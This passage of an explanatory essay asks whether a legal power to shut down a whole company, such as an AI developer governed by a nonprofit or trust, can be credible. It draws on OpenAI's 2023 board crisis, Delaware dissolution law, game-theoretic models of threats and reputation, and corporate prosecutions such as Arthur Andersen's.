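# Can a Power to Shut Down an Entire Company Be Credible When It Is Needed?

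## What it means to have the power to shut down a company

A shutdown power is the legal ability to end a whole company's operations or its existence. An overseer is whoever holds that power: a board of directors, a trust, a court, a prosecutor or a regulator. American states create corporations by granting them charters, and by the 1890s state courts were revoking some of those charters for misconduct. The subject has drawn new attention because two leading developers of artificial intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic, placed their businesses under bodies that do not answer to investors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that both did so because they feared a company devoted only to profit would make unsafe choices when those paid better. That does not necessarily mean such a body could close the company in an emergency,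 or that the company would take more care because of it.

OpenAI's directors came close to this question in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The remaining executives told them that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would defeat its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things people can) benefits all of humanity. Helen Toner, one of the directors, answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records how Sutskever, another director who had favored the dismissal, described the exchange under oath in October 2025. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but at that point "the answer was definitely 'No' for me." Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless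 the board leaves* includes the letter in which staff called for the board to resign, quoted Toner's remark, and told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI." Sutskever signed a letter backing Altman's return, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified that the aim was to save the company from destruction.

The board had used its ordinary power to dismiss an executive, and other people then threatened to bring the company down by leaving. Toner had not proposed closing anything, but the exchange shows that a statement of principle may carry little weight, even among people who accept the same mission. The exchange also depended on some points of company law.

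### Who runs a company, and for whom

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its stockholders (or shareholders) normally elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. Who they must serve depends on the kind of corporation.

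Directors of an ordinary for-profit company are expected to put the stockholders' interests first. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the norm is that financial returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. Judges give directors a good deal of room in applying this norm, so a board does not break the law merely by being cautious.

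A nonprofit corporation has no owners and may not distribute its surplus, and its directors serve its stated purpose. Its board is typically self-perpetuating, with sitting directors choosing their successors. Toner sat on such a board. An OpenAI lawyer warned her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. Toner called this intimidation and replied that the nonprofit mission came first, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). The lawyer's point would have been hard to ignore on an ordinary company's board, but it was at least debatable on a nonprofit's, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and the business was only a means to it.

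The public benefit corporation falls between these two. It is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and its directors may weigh that purpose against profit. But the form gives nobody outside the company much power to make them do so. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are harsher, and think the form would do little to stop a company from treating its public purpose as a pretext.

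At both OpenAI and Anthropic, another body has power over the public benefit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit business under it in 2019. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Anthropic added its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the corporate form was not enough by itself. The trust holds special shares that have almost no financial value but let its trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the company sees this as "a kind of modest experiment."

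In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "mission guardians" for people in such positions, who do not answer to investors and may put the company's mission above profit. They also call them "agents without principals." The 	description is fair, since investors cannot vote the guardians out in the usual way and humanity, the supposed beneficiary, has no vote.

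### The legal routes

There are five main ways to end a company by legal decision. They differ most in whose agreement the overseer needs.

| Route | Who starts it | Who else must agree | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dissolution | The board | Holders of a majority of the voting stock | A shell that may settle its affairs but not trade |
| Replacement of directors by a controlling nonprofit or trust | The nonprofit or trust | The new directors, then stockholders if the directors want dissolution | The whole company, until the new directors act |
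| Revocation of the charter | A state attorney general | A judge | A winding-up under the court's control |
| Loss of a licence | A regulator | Nobody inside the company, though a court may review the decision | A company that exists but may not do the licensed work |
| Criminal conviction | A prosecutor | A jury or judge, unless the company pleads guilty | Whatever the fine and the loss of customers leave |

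Delaware is the natural example because OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 275 of the state's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, governs voluntary dissolution. A majority of the whole board must first resolve that the company should dissolve. The board then calls a meeting of stockholders, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve. Shares that aren't voted count toward that total, so not voting has the same effect as voting "no." Even after stockholders approve, the board may drop the plan if its resolution kept that option open. Stockholders can also dissolve the company without the board, but only if every stockholder entitled to vote consents in writing, which will not happen in a company with thousands of investors.

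Filing a certificate with the state then dissolves the company, but it continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court directs, to sue and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains to stockholders. It may not carry on its business during that time. The process is meant to get creditors paid, and it transfers property rather than destroying it. An AI company's property would include its trained models, and a buyer could keep running them unless somebody had arranged otherwise. Under the Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter*, a corporation can also revoke its dissolution within the same three years.

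Nonprofits are easier to dissolve. If a nonprofit has no members with a right to vote on dissolution, section 276 lets a majority of the directors then in office dissolve it without a second vote.

A controlling nonprofit or trust acts indirectly, through the directors it appoints. According to Fried and Reiter, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. It could in principle choose directors who favor dissolution, but their resolution would still need stockholder approval. Directors could achieve much the same result without that approval by ordering the work to stop and leaving the legal entity in place, because they have the authority to run the business. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's written approval for any "Deemed Liquidation Event" (a term that in investment contracts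 usually covers mergers and sales of the company) or any sale of its material assets. This veto lets the Foundation block someone else's plan to sell the company, but not close the company itself.

The remaining routes need no consent from anyone in the company. Under section 284, Delaware's attorney general may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. If the court agrees, it can appoint trustees or receivers to wind the company up. The wording is broad, but H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a note in an open-access law casebook, describes revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Its example is Backpage, a classified-advertising business that repeatedly ran advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Delaware cancelled Backpage's companies in 2018. Courts elsewhere have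 differed on what justifies revocation. In 1899 an Illinois medical school lost its charter for selling degrees at $25 each, though the court never found that it had committed a crime. In 1912 Tennessee's supreme court restored the charter of a baseball club that had broken the law by playing on Sundays.

Loss of a licence matters only in trades that require one. A bank that loses its charter can no longer take deposits, whatever its stockholders want. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a similar proposal for AI, under which every developer would need a federal charter and the regulator could withdraw it from a company that behaved unsafely enough. They note that a developer might escape by moving abroad.

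A criminal conviction can end a business through the sentence itself or through its consequences. *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Ramirez, 2005) points to the federal sentencing guidelines, which set fines for "criminal purpose organizations" high enough to strip them of their assets. A company whose main business is lawful does not fall into that class, but a conviction can still end it if customers leave and agencies withdraw permissions. Ramirez wants a more deliberate penalty, arguing that because a corporation cannot go to prison or feel shame, and replacing a few guilty officers leaves it much as it was, the state "may need to 'kill' a few corporations in order to deter the rest." This argument for shutdown as a deterrent depends on the state actually shutting down a company now and then.

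### What a shutdown power is not

Switching off an AI system is a technical act, separate from shutting down a company. Engineers can switch off one model while the company trains another, and copies of a company's models can keep running on somebody else's machines after the company dissolves.

A partial stop, such as halting a release, holds back one model, product, training run or market but lets the company keep operating. According to Fried and Reiter, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block actions of OpenAI Group that relate to safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's restructuring, says only that the committee "supposedly" has this right. The campaign also notes that OpenAI Group's directors must set aside stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Fiduciary duty to investors is therefore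 a poor excuse for inaction on those matters. Partial stops do far less damage than closing a company, and an overseer who can order one will seldom have reason to do anything more drastic.

Dismissing a chief executive changes who runs a company. The OpenAI directors meant to do only that, and Toner later said the goal was to strengthen the company.

A power to shut down a company differs from bankruptcy, which is a procedure for debts a company cannot pay. Many bankrupt companies keep trading under a court's protection and come out smaller. A shutdown power can end a solvent company, which matters for AI oversight because a dangerous AI developer would probably be rich.

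In this literature, the phrase "kill switch" can mean the reverse of what a newcomer would expect. Fried and Reiter use it for the power of a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders to end the oversight by terminating the Trust and removing the directors it appointed. (Anthropic prefers "failsafe.") "Override" is a clearer word for any such power, whether investors, founders or others hold it. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no such switch and "partly insulated" if they do.

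### Three tests

For any power to shut down a company, we can ask whether it is legally available, whether the overseer would use it, and whether using it would stop the harm.

Legal availability can be checked by reading the documents and counting the votes. The official overseer often holds only part of the power. A board may need its stockholders' approval, for example, and an attorney general may have to persuade a judge. Availability also depends on time, because a power that takes a year of litigation to use can't stop a danger that will arrive next month.

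Willingness to use the power is harder to judge from documents. Sutskever's testimony is typical in that it supports a shutdown in some imaginable extreme case but not in the case at hand. According to what Fried and Reiter call the standard critique, guardians will always decide against acting in the case at hand, because founders, investors and employees paid in shares constantly pressure them and nothing rewards them for holding out. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen but worry more that guardians answerable to nobody will act too readily, hurting investors and setting back their own mission. An overseer therefore has to be willing to use its power in the right cases but not in others, and the company has to be able to tell that it is.

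Shutting down a company does not necessarily prevent the harm, because others may continue its work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that it does no good for one AI laboratory to move cautiously if its competitors race on, and Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" firms to rush into whatever business a guarded one gives up. The closed company's staff can also join other firms, and its models can be transferred to new owners. If only one company can build the dangerous technology, closing it may prevent most of the harm, but if five others are a few months behind, closing it delays the harm by a few months.

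A power can pass one of these tests and fail another. The directors of a nonprofit with no voting members can dissolve it by simple majority, so that power is readily available. But if the nonprofit's main asset is a controlling stake in an AI company, the vote ends only the nonprofit. The stake passes to a new owner, and the company keeps operating.

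## When a threat to shut down a company is believable

An overseer who expects a closure to achieve little has little reason to order one, and the company's leaders can work this out. A small model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose, makes both sides' reasoning easier to follow.

The game has two moves. First, the company's leaders either comply with the overseer's safety demands or take a risk that the overseer has forbidden. If they take the risk, the overseer either closes the company or tolerates the risk. Game theorists solve such a game backwards, by working out what the overseer would do and then what leaders who foresee this would do.

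### What the overseer would do

Suppose the leaders have taken the risk. Let H be the expected harm of letting the company continue, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Closing the company prevents only a share q of that harm, because people and technology can move elsewhere. Let c be everything the overseer loses by closing the company, including money, influence, reputation and political support.

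If the overseer tolerates the risk, the expected loss is H. If the overseer closes the company, the loss is the harm that happens anyway, (1 − q)H, plus c. Closing is therefore better only if qH is greater than c.

A threat to close the company is credible if the overseer would still find it worth carrying out when the time came. If H = 100, q = 0.3 and c = 40, closing prevents 30 in harm and costs 40, so the threat is not credible. If q rises to 0.6, closing prevents 60 at the same cost, and the threat becomes credible. If the company then grows until c doubles to 80, the threat is no longer credible, even though the danger is just as large and closing would still prevent 60 of it. The expected harm would have to rise above 133 before the overseer acted.

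The overseer's legal power is identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the company's charter.

### What the company would do

The threat can deter the leaders even if they aren't sure the overseer will carry it out. Let π be the probability they put on a closure, g what they gain by taking the risk, and L what they lose if the overseer closes the company. The threat deters them only if πL is greater than g. If g = 10 and L = 50, π has to be above 0.2.

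If the leaders knew q, H and c exactly, π would be either 0 or 1, but they usually don't. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should put a subjective probability on every later choice in a game, and π is one such probability. Suppose the leaders know that closing would prevent 30, but know only that c lies somewhere between 20 and 60, with every value equally likely. The chance that c is below 30 is one in four, so π is 0.25 and they comply. They comply even if c is really 40 and the overseer would never have acted, because they can't tell that the threat is empty.

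L is the loss to the people who decide, which may be much smaller than the loss to the company. If they can move to a partner firm and keep 80 percent of what they had, L falls from 50 to 10. Even if closure were certain, they would then lose no more than they gain by taking the risk, so no value of π is high enough to deter them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) made the general point that someone who arranges beforehand to share a threatened loss with others may become so visibly immune that nobody bothers to make the threat.

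Compliance also has to be safe, because, as Schelling pointed out, a threat of destruction deters only if it carries an implicit promise to spare an opponent who complies. Suppose the leaders put the chance of closure at 0.4 if they take the risk and at 0.25 if they don't. Taking the risk then adds only 0.15 to the chance of closure, an average loss of 7.5, which is less than the 10 they gain, so they take it. An overseer known for closing companies on weak grounds is easy to believe but deters less than one who reserves closure for real violations. This gives some support to Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who act too readily.

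### Too early, then too late

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows how large the danger is. With a new technology, the evidence usually arrives slowly, and the other quantities change in the meantime.

Suppose a young company's work has a one-in-ten chance of leading to harm of 100, so the expected H is 10. Few people outside the company know how to do the work, so q is 0.9, and few people depend on the company, so c is 10. Closing it would prevent an expected harm of 9, which is less than c, so the overseer waits. Some years later the danger is clear and H is 100. By then the know-how has spread, so q has dropped to 0.3, and more customers and investors depend on the company, so c has risen to 40. Closing it would prevent a harm of 30, which is still less than c, so the overseer again does not act. Both decisions are reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

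An overseer who realizes early on that the losses from closure will be too large later still has no reason to close the company early. The early H already counts all the harm that would follow from never acting, and it is only 9, while c is 10. If c were 8 at the start, the overseer would close the company at once. But nine times out of ten, the company would have done no harm, and the overseer could not show whether this one would have.

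Waiting is sometimes the right choice. If q had fallen only to 0.6 by the later date, the overseer could have left the harmless companies open and closed the dangerous one, preventing a loss of 60 by accepting a loss of 40. The trap arises only when evidence arrives more slowly than the power decays. A company can speed up the decay by growing or spreading its technology. Schelling thought the best defense against a threat was to carry out the act it was meant to prevent before anyone had made the threat.

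### Promising in advance

When the time came, the overseer did not want to shut the company down, but would have liked the company to believe the threat. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) worked out the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and the committee for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics singled it out as the article's key insight.

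One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never build dams and levees to protect them. But they know that once the houses exist, it will make sense for the government to protect them, so they build, and army engineers then build the levees. A company that becomes indispensable before its overseer is ready to act is in much the same position as the houses.

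Kydland and Prescott called a policy "consistent" if, at each date, the policymaker picks the best action while taking everyone's past decisions as given. This calculation leaves out the effect that expectations about the later action had on those earlier decisions. The omission is easy to see in the first example, where q was 0.3 and the threat was empty.

| What happens | Result for the overseer | Result for the company's leaders |
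|---|---|---|
| The company complies | 0 | 0 |
| The company takes the risk and the overseer tolerates it | −100 | +10 |
| The company takes the risk and the overseer closes it | −110 | −40 |

Once the leaders have taken the risk, tolerating it is better than closing by 10. But if they had been certain of a closure they would have complied, and the overseer would have been better off by 100. An overseer who could make closure automatic would do better than one who stays free to choose, provided the company then complied more than about one time in eleven. (This ignores closures ordered by mistake, which a rigid rule would make more likely.)

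Kydland and Prescott insisted that their policymakers are neither short-sighted nor selfish, and that they weigh the entire future correctly. Such failures still occur because nothing makes later policymakers count the effect of their choices on decisions that other people have already made. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought the surprising part of the result was that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting interests. So appointing a kinder or wiser overseer does not, by itself, make a shutdown threat credible.

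Schelling had asked how anyone could make such a promise binding in practice. A person might stake a reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay or standing depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other consequences. In the model, using such an agent amounts to giving the decision to someone with a low c. If the commitment holds, the company knows it has the last chance to avoid a disaster. But Schelling also found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves like this.

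A threat to shut down a company is especially hard to commit to. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible, because once the forbidden act has happened, both sides would rather agree that it didn't quite count. A threat to close the company "if it becomes unsafe" leaves a lot of room for judgment. A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as training a model above a stated size without an audit, leaves less, though it may cover harmless conduct. If the company crosses the line anyway, the threat has already failed to deter it, and the only reason left to carry it out is the commitment itself, which both sides then want to escape.

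The company can also advance in small steps. Schelling noticed that this works well when retaliation "comes only in the large economy size." Suppose q = 0.6 and c = 40. Closing the company over a single risk with an expected harm of 100 prevents 60, which is more than c. If the leaders split the same risk into ten steps of 10 and the overseer judges each step separately, a closure prevents only 6 each time, which is less than c. Schelling's answer was to divide the punishment too. A donor country can hardly threaten to end all foreign aid over one misuse of funds, but it can cut the aid a little after each. Similarly, an overseer needs to be able to order partial stops as well as close the company.

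### Threats that leave something to chance

An overseer who can't credibly threaten to close a company may still be able to start something that might end it. Schelling illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster that one does not fully control.

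In the earlier case, where closing the company leaves the overseer worse off by 10, the overseer could instead open a public investigation. Suppose this has a one-in-four chance of putting the company out of business, because it may scare off lenders and customers. The leaders then face an expected loss of 12.5, which is more than the 10 they gain from the risk, while the overseer's expected loss is only 2.5. As long as the leaders can still end the investigation by backing down, an overseer might well accept that loss for a good chance of avoiding harm of 100.

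For the threat to work, the overseer must not fully control whether the company is shut down. If the overseer says only that it *may* close the company, it admits that it may decide not to. If the company then goes ahead and is not closed, its leaders will have confirmed their suspicion that the overseer would not act.

Schelling also distinguished between threats meant to keep someone from starting and threats meant to make someone stop. Making someone stop is harder, because the pressure usually has to begin immediately and continue until the other side gives in. An overseer who learns of a dangerous project after it has begun faces this harder task. An action certain to cause ruin can't apply continuing pressure, but one that creates a small risk of ruin each week can.

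Brinkmanship has drawbacks for an overseer. Other people can use it too, as OpenAI's employees did against the directors in November 2023. It also works only if the leaders have enough to lose. If they can keep most of their value by moving to a partner, so that L is 10, a one-in-four chance of collapse gives them an expected loss of 2.5, and they will not give in.

### Reputation, and the overseer who can act only once

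People often carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them, so that others will believe the next one. Whether this is rational proved surprisingly hard to answer. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) posed the question with a story about a chain store facing a series of local rivals, and warned readers not to treat the story as a model of a real situation.

Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, describes a chain with a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. The chain earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 where it shares the market, and nothing where it fights a price war. Common sense suggests fighting the early rivals to scare off the rest. If the chain fights the first seven and this keeps only the next nine away, it has earned 45 by then, compared with 40 for giving way in all 20 towns.

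But in the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market there whatever it did before. The last rival knows this and enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep a rival out of the twentieth, so the chain shares the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival enters.

Selten did not find this persuasive as advice. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes him admitting that he was inclined to fight, and remarking that mathematically trained people accept the logic of the induction but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior."

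Two 1982 articles showed that rivals' slight doubt about what kind of chain they face is enough to make its threat to fight believable, as common sense suggests. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let rivals suspect that the chain might be "strong," meaning that it prefers to fight. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) let them suspect that it might follow a fixed rule of always fighting. In both, an ordinary chain, which dislikes fighting, imitates the tough one as long as enough towns remain. In Kreps and Wilson's example, rivals who see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong stay out whenever more than ten towns are left.

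Kreps and Wilson's result applies directly to an overseer who deals with several companies in turn, because the payoffs in the table above have the same structure as theirs. A single company complies if it thinks the chance that the overseer is tough is greater than b, which is g divided by L, or 0.2. In their solution, when n companies are still to be dealt with, including the current one, the threshold is b raised to the power n. That is 20 percent with one company left, 4 percent with two, 0.8 percent with three, and 0.16 percent with four.

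Closing one company is a net loss of 10 for the overseer, while each later company that complies spares the overseer a loss of 100. With 19 companies still to come, a closure makes up for that loss if it makes each of them just over half a percentage point more likely to comply. A regulator or prosecutor responsible for a whole industry therefore has a good reason to close one company to deter the others, even when that closure does more harm than good on its own.

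A board or trust that oversees one company has no such reason, because once it has closed the company, there is no later round in which to benefit from the reputation. Milgrom and Roberts made the corresponding point about a firm facing a single rival: if the rival enters despite the threat, the firm will prefer to share the market. An overseer with one company is always in the position of a chain store in its last town, so its threat works only if the company believes the chance of closure is the full 20 percent.

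Partial stops are the most obvious other way for the overseer to earn a reputation, because it can use them repeatedly and the company survives to remember them. They would certainly make further partial stops more believable. They are weaker evidence that the overseer would order a shutdown, since a board that blocks a product release at a cost of 2 has not shown that it would accept a cost of 40. The company may be building a reputation as well. When Kreps and Wilson allowed for doubt on both sides, the result was a game of chicken in which each side kept fighting at a loss, hoping the other would give in first.

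Closures by other overseers might also help, if they persuade companies in general that closures happen. But then the overseer who bears the burden of a closure does so for the benefit of other overseers. Even a regulator that oversees many companies may not care enough about the future. With the payoffs used here, Kreps and Wilson's analysis implies that an overseer will back down at the first test if it gives each case less than one-eleventh of the weight of the one before. An official who is about to leave office may give future cases nearly that little weight.

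Reputations of this kind are also easy to lose. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one act of toleration proves that the overseer is soft, and every later company takes the risk. Kreps and Wilson also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small initial doubt. Their work shows that reputation can make a threat believable among rational people, but we can learn how often it does so only from the record.

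### An overseer who would mean it

The cost c depends heavily on who the overseer is. Suppose that 25 of the 40 in the first example is personal (income, standing and political support) and the other 15 is the good the company would have done for its mission. An overseer who cares only about the mission ignores the 25, so c falls to 15. Closing the company still prevents only 30, but that is now more than c, so the threat is credible with no change to q or H.

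This is the best case for giving a shutdown power to people like the directors of a nonprofit or the trustees of a trust. Schelling mentioned a military version, in which the means of retaliation would go to whoever had the strongest resolve. The threat can work even if the company isn't sure that its overseers are like this. With g = 10 and L = 50, the company only has to believe that the chance is above one in five. Kreps and Wilson observed that deterrence may come from appearing willing to fight rather than from being willing. Toner's remark about the destruction of OpenAI was evidence that at least one director might shut the company down, and Sutskever's testimony was evidence in the other direction.

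A weakness of this argument is that devotion to a mission removes only the personal part of the cost c. Overseers may believe that their company is the most careful one in a dangerous field and that the world needs it. If that belief raises the mission part of the cost from 15 to 35, they will not close the company to prevent a harm of 30, however little they care about money. OpenAI's executives made a similar argument in November 2023.

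Devotion to the mission doesn't raise q either, and it may make the overseer more sensitive to it. An angry overseer might close a company even though its rivals would carry on the same work, but one who cares only about results will not. If rivals are so close behind that q is 0.1, closing the company prevents only 10 in harm, which doesn't justify even a loss of 15 to the mission. A purely mission-minded overseer's threat is therefore least believable when companies are in a close race.

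An overseer who also cares about keeping promises is harder to talk out of closing a company. In the first example, the harm from closing exceeds the benefit by 10, so an overseer who places a value of more than 10 on keeping a public commitment will still close the company. Such an overseer resembles Milgrom and Roberts's firm that follows a rule, and would deter almost any company whose leaders have enough to lose. But if the threat fails, this overseer will carry out a closure that does more harm than good, and anyone who appoints such a person has to accept that in advance.

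The company's leaders also have time to find out what kind of overseer they have. Unlike a shopkeeper, who can only guess how a distant chain store will react, they may have sat in meetings with their overseers for years and watched how they handle smaller disputes. With g = 10 and L = 50, the risk is worth taking only if the leaders are more than 80 percent sure that the overseers will back down. After a few years, they may well be that sure.

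## Why prosecutors rarely put large companies out of business

Kreps and Wilson's reasoning implies that a prosecutor who deals with one company after another has a good reason to destroy one, so that the rest believe the next threat. American federal prosecutors have been in that position for decades, but the main lesson they drew from the best-known prosecution to end a big firm, that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, was not to do it again.

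Lawyers call a criminal case that ends a company the "corporate death penalty," although the loss of licences, government contracts or customers usually does more damage than the sentence itself. A company is "too big to jail" if prosecutors hold back because they think its collapse would hurt too many other people. The phrase echoes "too big to fail," which describes the same worry about banks that run out of money.

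### Why a harsher penalty can deter less

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break the law if they expect to gain more than they lose. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. It is $1 million whether the state catches half of all offenders and fines them $2 million each, or catches one in a hundred and fines them $100 million each. Investigators are expensive, while a fine only transfers money, so under certain assumptions Becker favored rare, very heavy fines.

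James Andreoni argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that raising the penalty lowers the chance of conviction, because jurors who might be punishing an innocent person want to be surer of guilt when the punishment is severe. If doubling a penalty from 10 to 20 cuts the chance of conviction from 60 percent to 25 percent, the expected penalty falls from 6 to 5.

Prosecutors are reluctant to punish large companies severely even before a case reaches a jury. Werle (2019), in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, imagines bank managers who can earn $500 million from an illegal service, with a one-in-ten chance that the government catches and prosecutes the bank. A $5 billion fine would reduce the expected profit to zero. But the managers know that regulators think a fine of $2 billion or more could set off a financial crisis, so they expect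 to pay $2 billion at most. That makes the expected fine $200 million and leaves an expected profit of $300 million.

Werle's formal model has five main premises:

1. Managers break the law when it pays them to.
2. To make them bear the full cost of a crime, the penalties on the company and its managers together must equal the harm divided by the chance of conviction. A crime that does $500 million of harm and leads to conviction one time in ten calls for $5 billion.
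3. Managers can pay only what they own, which might be $50 million between them.
4. The government will not take more from the company than it thinks the economy can stand, here $2 billion.
5. Enforcement budgets are fixed, so prosecutors can't simply catch more offenders.

Fines then reach at most $2.05 billion, far short of the $5 billion needed. Werle concludes that only personal punishment, such as prison or a ban from the industry, can make up the difference. Short prison terms may be enough, because much of the pain comes at the start.

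The cap also gives companies less reason to confess. Prosecutors offer a lower fine to a company that reports its own crimes, but in Werle's example a bank that keeps quiet expects to lose only $200 million. The bank benefits from reporting only if the reduced fine is below that amount, which means a discount of more than 90 percent from the $2 billion cap. If the crime is so serious that even the discounted fine would exceed the cap, the bank pays the same amount whether or not it cooperates.

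The most doubtful premise is that managers know where the cap is. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas faced charges of helping clients evade American sanctions. Its chief executive and the governor of the Bank of France asked American officials for leniency, and French leaders up to the president warned in public of the damage to their economy. The bank still had to plead guilty and pay $8.9 billion. But Werle cites a newspaper calculation that the Scottish bank RBS had paid over ten times as much per dollar of illegal business, and BNP's shares rose more than 3 percent after the announcement. So the lobbying may well have worked, but a manager who had counted on a cap of $2 billion would have been badly wrong. As in the earlier model, uncertainty about what the overseer will tolerate gives the threat some force.

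### When the company believes the threat

The problem Werle describes is that companies doubt the threat of being put out of business. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) shows that the threat can also backfire when companies fully believe it.

A company with thousands of employees can reduce wrongdoing but can't eliminate it. Suppose a firm worth 100 expects ten violations, each with a 30 percent chance of being exposed, and a single exposed violation will shut it down. Its chance of survival is about 3 percent. A monitoring system that halved the violations would raise this to 17 percent, which is worth 14 to the owners. If each exposed violation instead brought a fine of 20, the same system would save them 30 on average. A system that cost 20 would be worth buying under the fines but not under the threat of shutdown, even though shutdown is the harsher penalty.

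The result reverses for a firm with little wrongdoing. If it expects two violations and can prevent one, monitoring is worth 21 under the death penalty and only 6 under the fines. Hamdani and Klement accept that severe penalties work in some cases, but they expect such penalties to fail in large, decentralized firms, where penalties on the firm matter most because individual wrongdoers are hard to find.

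The threat of closure can also fail to deter wrongdoing in accounting and law partnerships, where the partners are both the owners and the potential wrongdoers. A partner who breaks the law puts a share of the firm at risk, but one who expects colleagues' wrongdoing to destroy the firm anyway has less to lose by joining in. Hamdani and Klement would rely more on fines and hold a firm criminally liable only when wrongdoing is widespread in it. Schelling thought every threat needs a promise to spare those who behave reasonably well, and their proposal would restore that promise.

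### Arthur Andersen

Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid a huge accounting fraud. As the government began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff destroyed records. The firm was indicted on March 7, 2002, on a single count of obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003).

The prosecutors had tried to avoid a trial. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* summarizes the account of Samuel Buell, a former Enron prosecutor. By his account, Andersen refused to plead guilty. It also refused a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the prosecutors would drop the charge after a set period if the firm cooperated and reformed. Andersen rejected this offer both before and after the indictment, and insisted that the government clear it of any wrongdoing. The threat of prosecution did not get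 the company to settle, so the prosecutors had to carry it out or back down in public.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. The firm received a mild sentence of a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. But it had to stop auditing public companies, its core business, by the end of August. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. Ainslie adds that Andersen already had other troubles in the summer of 2001, so Enron may not have been the only cause of its collapse.

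In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Arthur Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. An overseer can refund a mistaken fine, but nobody could reassemble the firm's partners, staff and clients three years after the conviction.

The Justice Department changed its policy in January 2003, telling prosecutors to consider what a conviction would do to people who had no part in the crime. Deferred prosecution agreements became the usual way to deal with big companies. Andersen's collapse also left only four big accounting firms. When prosecutors investigated one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters a few years later, its lawyers argued that there were now too few firms to let another fail, and the government settled. This complicates the argument from reputation. Destroying Andersen showed the other firms that it could happen, but it also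 made each of them harder to replace, so destroying another would do more harm.

### HSBC and TD Bank

HSBC, a London-based bank, admitted in December 2012 that it had broken American laws against money laundering and trading with sanctioned countries. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had laundered at least $881 million through its American bank. HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid about $1.92 billion, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

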